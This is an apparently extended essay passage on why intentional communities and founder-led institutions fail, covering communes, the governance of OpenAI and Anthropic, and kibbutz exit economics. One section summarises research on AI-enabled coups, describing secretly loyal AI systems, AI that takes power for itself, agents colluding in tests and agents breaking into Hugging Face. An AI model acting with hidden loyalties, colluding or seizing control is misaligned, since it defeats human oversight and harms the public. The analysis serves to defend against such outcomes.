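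The figures from the 1990s fit the first half of this pattern. Each extra year of age multiplied a commune's odds of survival by about 1.08, so a commune ten years older than another had roughly twice the odds. Some of this may be because communes learn, but the same pattern would appear without any learning, because badly designed communes close first and leave the better ones behind. Founders of a new institution can focus mainly on getting through the early years only if communes do learn, since survival alone won't fix a bad design.

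Kitts also looked at the age of a commune's design, separately from the age of the commune itself. Communes were less likely to fail as their type became more established. Kitts found weaker evidence that old designs eventually went out of date. If this holds for other kinds of community, the first network state or the first city run with AI would start with two disadvantages, since both the community and its design would be new.

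Even a well-run community can die out as its members age. The Harmony Society, which George Rapp brought from Germany in 1805, had a thousand members by 1817. But Rapp taught that even married couples should be celibate, and the society slowly shrank as its members died. It outlived Rapp and the adopted son who succeeded him, then passed to an elected board and lasted until the early twentieth century. The Ephrata commune in Pennsylvania was also ageing when it became a field hospital during the Revolutionary War. Typhoid broke out, and Thies writes that the commune never recovered.

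Communities that don't require celibacy have a similar problem. In a 2019 article for the magazine *Communities*, the historian Tim Miller points out that founders are usually young and that their communities become less attractive to young people as the founders age. One of Miller's students joined a prosperous Catholic order as a novice and soon left because the other sisters were so much older. The founders' children often don't want to continue the community either.

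### What ended them

The causes of closure are harder to count than the closures, because one problem can lead to another. When members quarrel, some leave, and fewer people remain to bring in the harvest. A poor harvest then leads to arguments about who has been working. Anyone who wrote a commune's history had to choose which problem to start with, and former members had their own reasons for blaming the leader, the land or one another.

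Bader and colleagues received brief, firsthand replies from closed communes. Red Mountain, in California, closed after four years when somebody sold its land. A New Age farm in Colorado lasted from 1988 to 1999 on 50 acres. Its former members blamed people coming and going, bad leadership and the lack of a procedure for settling conflicts. Another Californian group closed after five years because a few key members had families to look after. Two or three busy people can be enough to end a group of fifteen, which is one plausible reason larger communes did better.

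Escribano, Lubbers and Molina, in *A Typology of Ecological Intentional Communities* (2020), studied 27 communities in Catalonia. Eight were squats, where the threat of eviction discouraged people from starting anything that would take years. One former resident said that the group would have stayed together if not for an eviction, but also that it did not start again elsewhere because its members turned to new projects once they heard about the eviction. A table of causes would list eviction, but a group with a stronger wish to stay together might have survived it.

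Many of the conflicts in Catalonia were about cleaning, noise, shared rooms and how to make decisions. In one squat, a couple expecting a baby couldn't get the others to change their habits and moved to a relative's house. Another resident moved into a caravan outside, then drove it to another province to escape the chaos. People who moved between communities most often went to one that shared less.

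There is some statistical support for sharing less. Thies found that communes which allowed some private property were more likely to succeed. Among the modern communes, those that shared income had lower odds of survival, other things being equal, but the difference was not statistically significant. Full sharing is possible, since the Hutterites, an old and flourishing religious movement, pool their property. But it seems to be a poor choice for groups without a bond as strong as theirs.

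Miller adds two causes that would be hard to measure. Building a community is more exciting than maintaining it, so energy drops once the houses are up. People who want to live in communities also often have strong visions of their own, so they start new projects instead of joining existing ones. Each issue of *Communities* carries notices for new projects that could succeed if their founders joined one another's.

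None of these figures measures founder capture. Bader and colleagues had data on whether a commune had a recognised leader, but not on whether members could overrule that leader, so they could not distinguish a tyrant from an elected chair. Of the communes with a leader, 86% survived, compared with 82% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Thies reports that communes with anarchic governance were more likely to succeed, but only "with some qualification", so this is weak evidence.

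### The 25-year standard

Much of this research goes back to Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied what keeps members committed. *Commitment and Social Organization* (Kanter, 1968) distinguished three types of commitment: to staying in the group, to its other members, and to its rules. Kanter's 1972 book applied the 25-year test to thirty nineteenth-century communities.

Kanter's 25-year cut-off loses information by treating a commune that closed after 24 years like one that closed after six months, and one that closed after 26 like the Shakers, who arrived from England in 1774 and still had a few members in 2019. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson objected that Kanter tested only whether communities with more ways of binding their members were more likely to pass the 25-year mark, not whether they lasted more years. He also noted that Kanter counted a community as celibate even if it had practised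 celibacy for only part of its history.

The standard is also nearly impossible for secular communities to meet. At a yearly risk of 16%, about one in eighty would last 25 years, compared with almost a third at the religious rate. Every community in Kanter's sample that passed the test was religious, so the sample can help show what distinguishes long-lived religious communities from the rest, but not what makes a secular community last. This limits its use for planning a city or a federation in which people won't share a faith.

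Other critics reject longevity as a measure of success. The researcher Jon Wagner called the 25-year mark arbitrary and wanted to judge communities by their own goals. Altus interviewed people who had lived in communes in the 1960s and 1970s and found that how long they had stayed had little to do with how fondly they remembered it. One man travelled many miles to talk about a group he had belonged to for a few weeks, nearly thirty years earlier. In the survey by Rubin and colleagues, a community's age explained less than 1% of the variation in satisfaction with how it made decisions.

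The right measure of success differs among the proposals about advanced AI. A meta-utopia is supposed to let communities close when their members prefer something else, so a community that closes early has not necessarily failed. A long reflection that broke up halfway would have failed at its main task.

### Communities that left no record

The survival figures all leave out communities that never got started. The writer Diana Leafe Christian estimates that 90% of attempts don't get past the initial stages (Fellowship for Intentional Community, *Starting a Community*, 2018). This is an experienced observer's guess, not a count, but if it is roughly right, the communities researchers hear of have usually already survived a stage that ends most attempts. Praxis, which has members and a signed agreement but no residents, is still at that stage.

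Even communities that people did build can vanish from the record. Miller, who keeps a database of 3,000 American communes, explains that many drift apart, and by the time someone notices, nobody remembers when it happened. To estimate how many had lasted about a generation, Miller counted those active in at least three different decades and found just over 800. This test is generous, since a commune that lasted only from 1969 to 1980 would pass. Many of the 800 are also student housing co-operatives or monasteries, where residents come and go and no founding generation has to hand over to its children. Miller estimates that the average American community lasts years, not decades.

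The modern directories also have gaps. An estimated 700 communes declined to be listed. The directories exclude traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the longest-lived communities, and any group that is violent or stops its members from leaving. A researcher who uses the directories will therefore miss most communities whose members stayed because they could not leave.

Some of the success of strict communes may be due to the kind of people who chose to join them. People willing to give up alcohol or hand over their savings were probably more devoted before they joined. The same rules might do much less for residents who came for jobs or low taxes.

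Nearly all the statistics are also American. The main exception is the Israeli kibbutzim, where economists have studied in detail who leaves. The communities in Catalonia had existed for ten years on average, and few were more than twenty years old. If people had founded them at a steady rate and their risk of closing never changed, an average age of ten years would imply a yearly risk of about 10%, between the two American figures for the nineteenth century. Either assumption could be wrong, and the sample was not random, but the result suggests that communities are short-lived outside America too. Communes on private American land also seldom need a government's permission to exist, so the record probably understates how often a hostile state would end communities that do need it.

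### Comparing communes with firms and states

Many organisations die young, so a yearly risk of 5% or 15% may be less unusual than it sounds. An essay in the magazine Aeon argues that communities fail about as often as businesses do. It reports that around 90% of start-ups fail, that more than 88% of the companies in the 1955 Fortune 500 are gone, and that companies in the S&P index last 15 years on average.

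The comparison between communes and companies is loose. The start-up figure has no time limit, so it can't be converted into a yearly risk. The Fortune 500 figure, spread over about sixty years, comes to roughly 3.5% a year, close to the rate for religious communes. But a company can leave that list by shrinking or merging, even if its employees keep their jobs, and large established firms are a poor match for a few dozen people on a new farm. Still, the comparison shows that a high failure rate alone is no evidence against communal living. The difference between communes of the same period is stronger evidence, since religious ones were almost four times as likely as secular ones to last ten years.

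It is much harder to say what any of this means for a city or a state. The average commune in the 1995 directory had 18 members, and Paul Romer wanted room for 10 million. The few very large groups in the directory don't help, because Bader and colleagues had good reason to discard their figures. One in Twisp, Washington, claimed 5,000 members in a town of 938. Applying the regression to a city of 10 million would give a chance of closing within five years of less than one in two thousand, but that estimate is worthless because it extrapolates from groups of ten or twenty people to one over half a million times their size.

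There is also reason to expect that large societies work differently from communes. In *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) note that the populations of political units have grown about a millionfold in 12,000 years, far too large for personal relationships to keep people cooperating. They test whether complex institutions do so instead. In a commune everyone knows who skipped their chores, but a city needs inspectors, courts and tax offices, which most of the communes in these studies never had to build.

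The lessons of communes apply only partly to cities. A city doesn't require its residents to share a kitchen, so it avoids many of the quarrels that broke up communes. But it would also lack some of their advantages. Commune members had chosen one another, shared a purpose and could talk things over at dinner, and quarrels still drove some of them out. Since a shared vision did not always settle disputes among a dozen friends, it would be rash to assume that it will do so among thousands of strangers.

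The Hutterites suggest one way around the problem of size. By Miller's figures, some 50,000 of them live in North America, in about 500 colonies of roughly a hundred people each. A federation of small communities, similar to a meta-utopia, could apply lessons from past communes more directly than a single large city could. It could also tolerate a high rate of closure if people whose community closed could easily join another.

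The authority that protects everyone's right to leave would have to be far more durable than past communes. To have a 90% chance of lasting a century, an institution needs a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.1%, roughly forty times lower than that of the religious communes in Stephan and Stephan's study. Even a ten-year reflection would need a yearly risk of about 1% to have the same chance of being completed.

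## How founders keep power, and what happens when they go

An authority meant to last a century has to outlast its founders, and many communes never created one that did. In some, the founder gained so much control that members could neither correct nor replace the founder. Others broke up because the founder had died or fled and nobody else had the authority to settle disputes. Several had both problems, one after the other.

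### How a founder becomes impossible to remove

Founder capture usually grows out of arrangements that seemed reasonable when the community was small, and seldom begins with force. Someone has to sign for the land, and this is often the founder or a company the founder controls, so a member who later challenges the founder is also challenging the landlord. The founder also decides who may join and prefers admirers, so even if the rules allowed a vote on the leadership, the founder would have picked the voters.

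The community's purpose also comes from the founder's own teaching, so the founder is the highest authority on what it means, and critics can be dismissed as having misunderstood it. Only the founder's circle sees the accounts and the lawyers' letters, so ordinary members hear of trouble late or not at all. The rules contain no procedure for removing the founder because nobody wanted one at the start.

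These arrangements reinforce one another. Members who owe their places to the founder rarely ask to see the accounts, and without seeing them they have no grounds for a challenge.

The sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma helps explain why people accept all this. For Weber, leaders have charismatic authority when followers believe they have extraordinary gifts. Such authority can be very strong, but it depends on belief in one person and doesn't pass to a successor the way an office does.

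### Oneida, 1848–1881

John Humphrey Noyes brought his followers to Oneida, New York, in 1848, after Vermont authorities charged him with adultery. The community grew to about 300 members and made a good living from animal traps and silk thread. Its members practised "complex marriage", in which every man counted as the husband of every woman, and Noyes and a few senior members supervised who slept with whom. Noyes was exempt from "mutual criticism", in which members sat in silence while others listed their faults.

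Noyes's power rested mainly on doctrine he had invented, so members who objected to the community's practices had to argue theology with him. In 1869 the community began to plan which members would have children together, and 53 young women signed a statement that they belonged first to God and then to Noyes as God's representative. Noyes fathered about ten of the 58 children born over the next decade.

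The succession failed because Noyes assumed he could pass on his leadership. In 1877 he made his son Theodore president. Theodore was a Yale-trained doctor who no longer shared his father's religious beliefs, and many members refused to accept him as their spiritual leader. His father took over again within a year. By then an opposition had formed around James Towner, a lawyer who had joined in 1874. Its members wanted a share in decisions that Noyes had always made himself, including those about the community's young women.

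Local clergymen were campaigning against Oneida at the same time. In June 1879 Noyes, fearing arrest for statutory rape, left for Canada during the night and never lived at Oneida again. That August the members gave up complex marriage on his advice. They could not agree on a new form of communal life, and on 1 January 1881 they turned the community into a joint-stock company with capital of $600,000. About 225 people received shares, based on half the value of the property they had brought in and the number of years they had spent in the community since the age of sixteen.

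After the commune failed, the Oneida company went on to make silverware and survived into the twenty-first century, partly because its factories did not depend on anyone's faith in Noyes. The members also had something valuable to divide, which gave them a reason to settle their quarrel rather than fight until nothing was left.

### Rajneeshpuram, 1981–1985

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch of about 64,000 acres in central Oregon for $5.75 million. Within four years they had built a town with a reservoir, an airstrip and several thousand residents. Rajneesh had stopped speaking in public shortly before the purchase. For more than three years he gave instructions mainly through his secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, who saw him daily and ran the corporations that held the land and money.

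This arrangement was more dangerous than ordinary one-man rule because Sheela could present any order as Rajneesh's wish, residents could not check, and Rajneesh could later say he had known nothing. How much he knew is still disputed. Either way, residents who had chosen to follow Rajneesh were governed by a small circle they had not selected and could not vote out.

In the autumn of 1984 the group tried to win control of the county government. It bused in several thousand homeless people to register as voters. Members of Sheela's circle also planned to keep other voters at home by making them ill, and they tested the plan by putting salmonella in the salad bars of ten restaurants in The Dalles, the county seat. The bacteria sickened 751 people, though nobody died. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers, and investigators established the real cause only a year later, after the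 leadership had split.

Sheela left for Europe in September 1985. Rajneesh then publicly accused her of the poisoning, attempted murder and wiretapping, and invited the police in. They found a laboratory and a bugging system that extended to Rajneesh's own rooms. Federal agents arrested Rajneesh in October. He pleaded guilty to immigration offences the following month and left the country, and the commune closed soon afterwards.

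Residents outnumbered Sheela's circle by perhaps a hundred to one, but they played almost no part in its fall. The circle broke up when its members quarreled and began to talk. Until then, outsiders could not prove what had happened.

### Auroville since 1968

Mirra Alfassa, whom followers call the Mother, founded Auroville near Pondicherry in southern India. Under the charter she wrote, the town belongs to nobody in particular and to humanity as a whole. But humanity as a whole cannot legally own land, so the Sri Aurobindo Society, a religious and educational body connected with her, owned the land and received the donations.

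Alfassa inaugurated the town in 1968 and died in 1973, leaving no agreed procedure for governing it. The society claimed control, many residents rejected the claim, and the society withheld money. The residents turned to the Indian government, which found serious irregularities in the management of the funds. Parliament passed an emergency law in 1980 that put the town under government management, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1982.

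The Auroville Foundation Act of 1988 made the arrangement permanent. It gave the property to a new foundation with three bodies: a governing board that the central government appoints, a residents' assembly and an international advisory council. For about three decades the board mostly let the residents run the town, although the law did not require it to. This restraint ended in 2021, when the government appointed a new secretary and a new board.

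The new leadership wanted to quickly build the city laid out in the original plan, starting with a circular road called the Crown. In December 2021 bulldozers cleared trees and part of a youth centre while residents tried to block them. Rival committees soon claimed to represent the residents, and foreign members worried about their visas, which require the foundation's support. In March 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the board in two disputes, one over environmental clearance for the road and the other over the board's power to appoint the town-planning council.

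Both camps appeal to Alfassa. The board notes that she planned for 50,000 people, while Auroville has only about 3,300 after more than half a century. Its opponents reply that she wanted the town to grow out of its residents' shared spiritual life, which nobody can create by order. She can no longer say which goal she would have put first, so whoever holds the legal power decides. The residents had accepted a new owner to escape the previous one, and they had no power to remove either.

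### What larger comparisons show

Three cases can show how founder capture works but not how common it is. The anthropologist Christoph Brumann compared many communes. Charismatic leaders founded two thirds of the communes in his sample, and only a quarter of those survived for more than fifteen years, according to a review by Peaceful Societies (2005). Brumann concluded that the longest-lasting communes, such as the Hutterite colonies, had not depended on charismatic leaders.

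The figure of a quarter is less damning than it sounds. It implies a yearly risk of dissolution of about 9%, which is between the rates for religious and secular communes in nineteenth-century America. At those rates, about 50% of religious communes and 7% of secular ones would last fifteen years. To blame charisma, we would also need to know the survival rate of communes without charismatic founders. Lancaster University Management School's *54 Degrees Issue 19* gives no numbers, but it describes a comparative study, evidently Brumann's, in which communes with less dominant leaders tended to last longer.

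The same study found that movements made up of several communes tended to be short-lived if one central commune was very dominant, and lasted longer if they worked more like a federation. In a meta-utopia, a world federation strong enough to discipline every member community, as Ramsahoye proposes, would resemble the dominant central commune more than the loose federation. The parallel is only suggestive, since the communes in Brumann's movements shared a doctrine and the communities of a meta-utopia would not.

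Hanna Kienzler, whose 2005 article on the Hutterites the review covers, disagrees with Brumann about their origins. Jakob Hutter, who led the group in the 1530s, saw himself as an apostle and was, in Kienzler's view, highly charismatic. Kienzler sees a trace of this in how colonies choose a new preacher. They draw a candidate's name from a hat, trusting God to guide the hand, and the German word for hat, *Hut*, resembles Hutter's name.

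The two views may be compatible. Hutter led the group for only about three years before the Austrian authorities executed him in 1536. His followers had to manage without him almost at once, and neither he nor any later leader could simply name an heir. If the two views are compatible, a charismatic founder does a community little harm unless he stays for decades.

### The case for a strong founder

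Many communities would not exist without a charismatic founder. In *Communities* (2026), a former member of two very unconventional groups recalls that charismatic leadership was essential to creating and sustaining them. The leader gave young people clear answers to confusing questions about how to live. People who have given up jobs and homes for an untested idea may need that kind of certainty to get through the hard early months.

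A leader can also decide quickly. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, a chapter on how groups restrain those in charge, acknowledges that hierarchy helps people coordinate towards shared goals, though it also tempts leaders to use their rank for themselves. Rajneeshpuram built a working town in less time than Auroville has spent in dispute over one road. New communities are most likely to fail in their early years, so speed and unity matter a good deal then.

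Investors often make the same bet on company founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that went public in the United States after 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares, which usually leaves founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the most promising companies can demand the best terms, which may explain much of the gap. Share prices also don't measure harm to anyone except shareholders.

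The benefits of a strong founder come mostly at the beginning and the dangers mostly later, so a sensible design would give founders real power and remove it on a schedule. Two leading AI companies have tried to limit their founders' power in other ways.

### OpenAI: a board that could fire but not replace

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it needed more money than donors would give, it set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board, whose duty was to the mission and not to investors. On paper this solved the problem of removing a founder, since the directors could dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder.

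OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later and that most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Gioino (2026) reports in *Harvard Law* that nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal right to remove Altman, but if it had insisted, it would have had no company left to govern.

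Gioino discusses a paper by the law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter on "mission guardians", directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission. They found only three companies that had ever had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2021, the guardians at Ben & Jerry's announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever, the parent company, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried argues that OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about safety left.

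Fried's verdict on safety is partly a guess, because it is hard to know how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had done nothing. The failure of the removal procedure is much clearer. Nobody had prepared the staff for the removal, and the directors had no successor the staff would follow.

In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation does this through a single special share, which gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The Foundation also owns about 26% of the company, and could sell that entire stake without losing control.

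The weak point is that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise themselves. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the restructuring's first year, found that nine of the eleven sit on both boards. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. Fried adds that Altman chose the current board, and doubts that the new structure constrains it any more than the old one did.

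The Foundation's wealth gives it another reason to be cautious about saying no. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), so a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation nearly $17 billion. In July 2026, with a stock market listing possible in 2027, OpenAI added the heads of two banks to its boards (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). This means the directors have more to lose by delaying a product, though it doesn't show that they will put money first.

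The strongest checks on OpenAI may now lie outside it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists concessions on safety and charitable assets that the state won before it let the restructuring go ahead. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also approved it. A year later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Delaware's justice department served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). State officials don't depend on OpenAI's staff or investors for their jobs, so they are harder to overrule than the directors of 2023. But they are slower and usually act after something has gone wrong.

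### Anthropic: a trust alongside the founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and designed its governance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The original design also limited the trustees by letting a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the required supermajority would grow over time (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that investors could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that outsiders couldn't judge how easily because the details were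 secret. Fried sees this provision as a strength, arguing that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will avoid the kind of confrontation that wrecked OpenAI's board.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). For the sale, it divided control among several classes of stock, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

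| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | The public and other investors | The remaining 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
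| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one |

The founders' share has some sensible limits. No single founder controls it, and if most of them cannot agree, it votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Lichtenberg notes that it disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, whereas the Trust's share has no end date. Unlike Oneida and Auroville, Anthropic has settled in advance what happens when its founders go. But the founders could easily stay for decades, and this rule does not remove them for bad conduct.

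The Trust looks weaker while the founders remain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the power meant to protect investors from overreaching trustees now belongs largely to the people the trustees are supposed to check. Employees could in principle side with the Trust, but at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive.

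A single vacancy can also matter. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one empty since a director resigned in May. The Trust therefore lacked the majority it was entitled to. The board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie. The trust agreement was still not public at that point.

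The trustees also need to be independent in practice. In August one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of the job influenced any decision, but making trustees wait some years before working for the company would remove the doubt with little downside. The filing gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so its influence depends almost entirely on whom it appoints.

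Both companies also leave their leaders to interpret the doctrine. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, observes that all the leading AI companies say they work for the benefit of humanity. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit. Trustees can hardly hold a founder to a mission that nearly any decision could serve. Sarah Kreps, one of those experts, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. So far, the Trust has not publicly overruled the founders.

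### Rulers who would not need followers

Corporate rules and commands work only if people obey them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could change this. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and a plot fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could do this work instead.

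They describe three ways a small group might take advantage of such systems. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which might go undetected as the system spread through the government and the army. Or a few people could have exclusive access to much better AI and use it to plan and carry out a seizure of power. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely plotters, and they say established democracies would not be immune.

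The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or inform. Suppose that each person has a 5% chance of doing so and decides independently. The chance that nobody does is 86% for three people (0.95³), 36% for 20, and less than one in 25,000 for 200. The 5% is invented, and real conspirators influence one another, but the chance falls steeply under any similar assumption. Copies of one AI system would not decide independently. If one copy obeys, the others probably will too, so a plotter could use thousands at little extra risk.

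Every commune leader had to keep at least a core of helpers willing. Noyes could not run Oneida once the younger members stopped accepting his authority, and he fled partly because he was no longer sure of them. Sheela needed people to grow the bacteria, plant the microphones and keep quiet about both, and some of them later testified. This need for helpers limited leaders' power, but often slowly, and it sometimes failed terribly as a check, as in the Peoples Temple. A founder whose security guards, accountants and engineers were all AI systems might not have to persuade anyone.

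Davidson and colleagues do not draw this inference, but OpenAI's 2023 crisis might have gone differently if AI had done nearly all the company's work. OpenAI's need for staff protected its founder, because they would not work without Altman. With AI doing the work, a threat to resign would have meant little. The board could have dismissed Altman and carried on, but he could equally have ignored the board if the AI took orders from him. The outcome would have depended on whose instructions the AI followed. A company's share classes don't settle that unless somebody builds the answer into the systems.

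A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objects that the plotter might not end up in charge, because they would have too few human helpers to monitor the AI and would have to trust it completely. An AI with aims of its own could then take power for itself. This is easy to imagine after agents colluded during OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The risk might deter a careful plotter, but it is also another reason for everyone else to worry about such coups.

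Such a coup might also fail for practical reasons. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people will provide most of these until robots can. Rival companies and governments would have capable AI too, and could use it to detect or resist a plot. The plotters would therefore need a large lead over everyone else, or AI systems with a secret loyalty that nobody finds. The argument is a forecast, since nobody has yet used AI in this way, and it is strongest when one group is far ahead.

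### Safeguards that the cases support

Keeping assets away from the founder helps only if the founder doesn't choose the people who hold them. Auroville's land never belonged to Alfassa's heirs, yet residents lost control of it, first to a society and then to a board that the government appoints. The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company but shares nine directors with it. A better arrangement would have several groups, such as residents, an outside court and a professional body, appoint the people who hold the assets, so that no group could fill a majority of the seats. Every vacancy would also need a deadline for filling it.

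A procedure for removing a leader needs testing before anyone has to use it. OpenAI's directors discovered in the middle of a crisis that they had little power in practice. With fixed terms, leaders would leave by default and need a vote only to stay. A community could also have its founder step aside for a few months every other year while a deputy runs everything. That would show whether the deputy can sign the cheques and whether people follow the deputy's instructions, while the founder could still come back to help. Noyes tried something like this with Theodore, but he chose the deputy himself and had no plan for what to do if it went badly.

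Overseers also need their own sources of information. At Rajneeshpuram everything passed through one secretary, and OpenAI's directors complained that they could not rely on what their chief executive told them. Anthropic has to notify its Trust before certain major actions, which is useful, but the company still describes those actions itself. Trustees would depend less on the people they are judging if they had their own auditors and a protected channel through which staff could reach them.

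Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones with several parties. Governments should buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. These measures are meant to recreate a check that communes had without planning it, in which several people could each refuse. A city run by AI could similarly require residents' representatives and an outside body to approve any change to whose orders the system obeys. The founder should not be able to make that change alone, even in an emergency, since that is when a founder is most likely to ask for it.

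## When leaving is too easy and when it is too hard

Members who cannot remove a founder may still be able to leave, and Nozick's meta-utopia relies on this to protect them. But when leaving was easy, past communities tended to lose the members they most needed. Founders often deliberately made leaving harder to prevent this, which gave whoever ran the community more power over everyone who remained.

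### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this problem in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with a firm, a school or a country can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit can also help the group, because departures show that members are dissatisfied and the group may change in response, according to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. Voice gives leaders more detail, because members can explain what is wrong, but it is usually harder and more stressful than leaving.

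But exit can weaken voice. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education are often the first to move their children to a private school, and they would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman (1994), in the magazine reprint *Exit voice loyalty*, describes voice as "fatally weakened" when an organisation loses its most valuable members. Some rulers take advantage of this. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, quotes Hirschman's remark that Latin American leaders long encouraged their enemies and critics to go into voluntary exile. The founder of a commune may be equally pleased when a critic leaves.

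Loyalty slows this process because people attached to a group stay and argue for longer. Hirschman thought that organisations like the Mafia, which suppress both exit and voice, were the most brittle.

Communes begin with an exit. Hirschman saw the hippies as part of an American tradition of "flight rather than fight", in which people who dislike the social order withdraw and set up on their own. He added that their withdrawal was so conspicuous that it came close to voice. A commune's founders have shown that they would rather leave than argue, so they may find it awkward to ask members to stay and argue.

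### Equal sharing as insurance

The best evidence on who leaves comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, which had about 120,000 members in 268 communities in 1995. For most of the twentieth century, nearly every kibbutz divided its income equally among its members, whatever work they did. Engineers who could earn far more in Tel Aviv had an obvious reason to leave, but most stayed for decades.

The economist Ran Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, treats equal sharing in the kibbutz as a form of insurance. The founders were young immigrants with similar training and prospects. In the early days, illness could keep half a kibbutz's workers in bed at once. Nobody knew who would become a gifted manager and who would be disabled at thirty, so everyone had a selfish reason to agree to share, as well as any socialist one.

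Abramitzky's model has two stages. In the first, identical people join the kibbutz, and each hands over assets worth K. In the second, half learn that they have high earning power, θH, and half learn that they have low earning power, θL. Each person then decides whether to stay. Those who leave keep their earning power but lose their share of the assets.

The kibbutz decides how much each kind of member may consume, cH and cL, under two limits. It can't hand out more than it has:

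½cH + ½cL ≤ ½θH + ½θL + K

And it has to offer each member at least their outside option, meaning what they could have by living elsewhere:

cH ≥ θH and cL ≥ θL

Because people dislike risk, they would all choose equal shares before learning their abilities. An equal share is the average income plus K. The more able members will accept it only if it is at least θH, which requires

K ≥ (θH − θL)/2

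So the common assets must be worth, per head, at least half the gap between what the two kinds of member could earn outside.

Suppose that half the members of a kibbutz could earn 100 outside and half could earn 40. If the kibbutz has no assets, equal shares come to 70. That is a good deal before members know their abilities, because someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income would accept about 63 for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or 40. Once they know, those who could earn 100 can gain 30 by leaving. They will stay only if the common assets yield at least 30 a head that they would forfeit by leaving, which raises the equal share to at least 100.

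If the assets yield only 10 a head, the equal share is 80 and the able members still want to leave. The kibbutz could pay them 100 each to stay, which leaves 60 for each of the others. If it insisted on equality and let them leave instead, the remaining half would divide all the assets and have 40 + 20 = 60 each, the same amount. With no assets, they would have only the 40 they could earn, and the insurance would be worth nothing to the people who turned out to need it.

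The rules of the kibbutz fit this account well. Members did not own their houses, and the bylaws forbade them to divide the kibbutz's property even if it dissolved. Swimming pools, tennis courts and cultural centres were attractive partly because nobody who left could take a share of them. In Stanford Magazine's *Puzzling Over the Kibbutz Conundrum* (2012), Abramitzky says that when you leave, you can take your brains but "can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool". Kibbutz policy also shaped members' skills. Braude (2019), in a review of Abramitzky's later book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, notes that members acquired skills specific to the kibbutz, which are worth less elsewhere.

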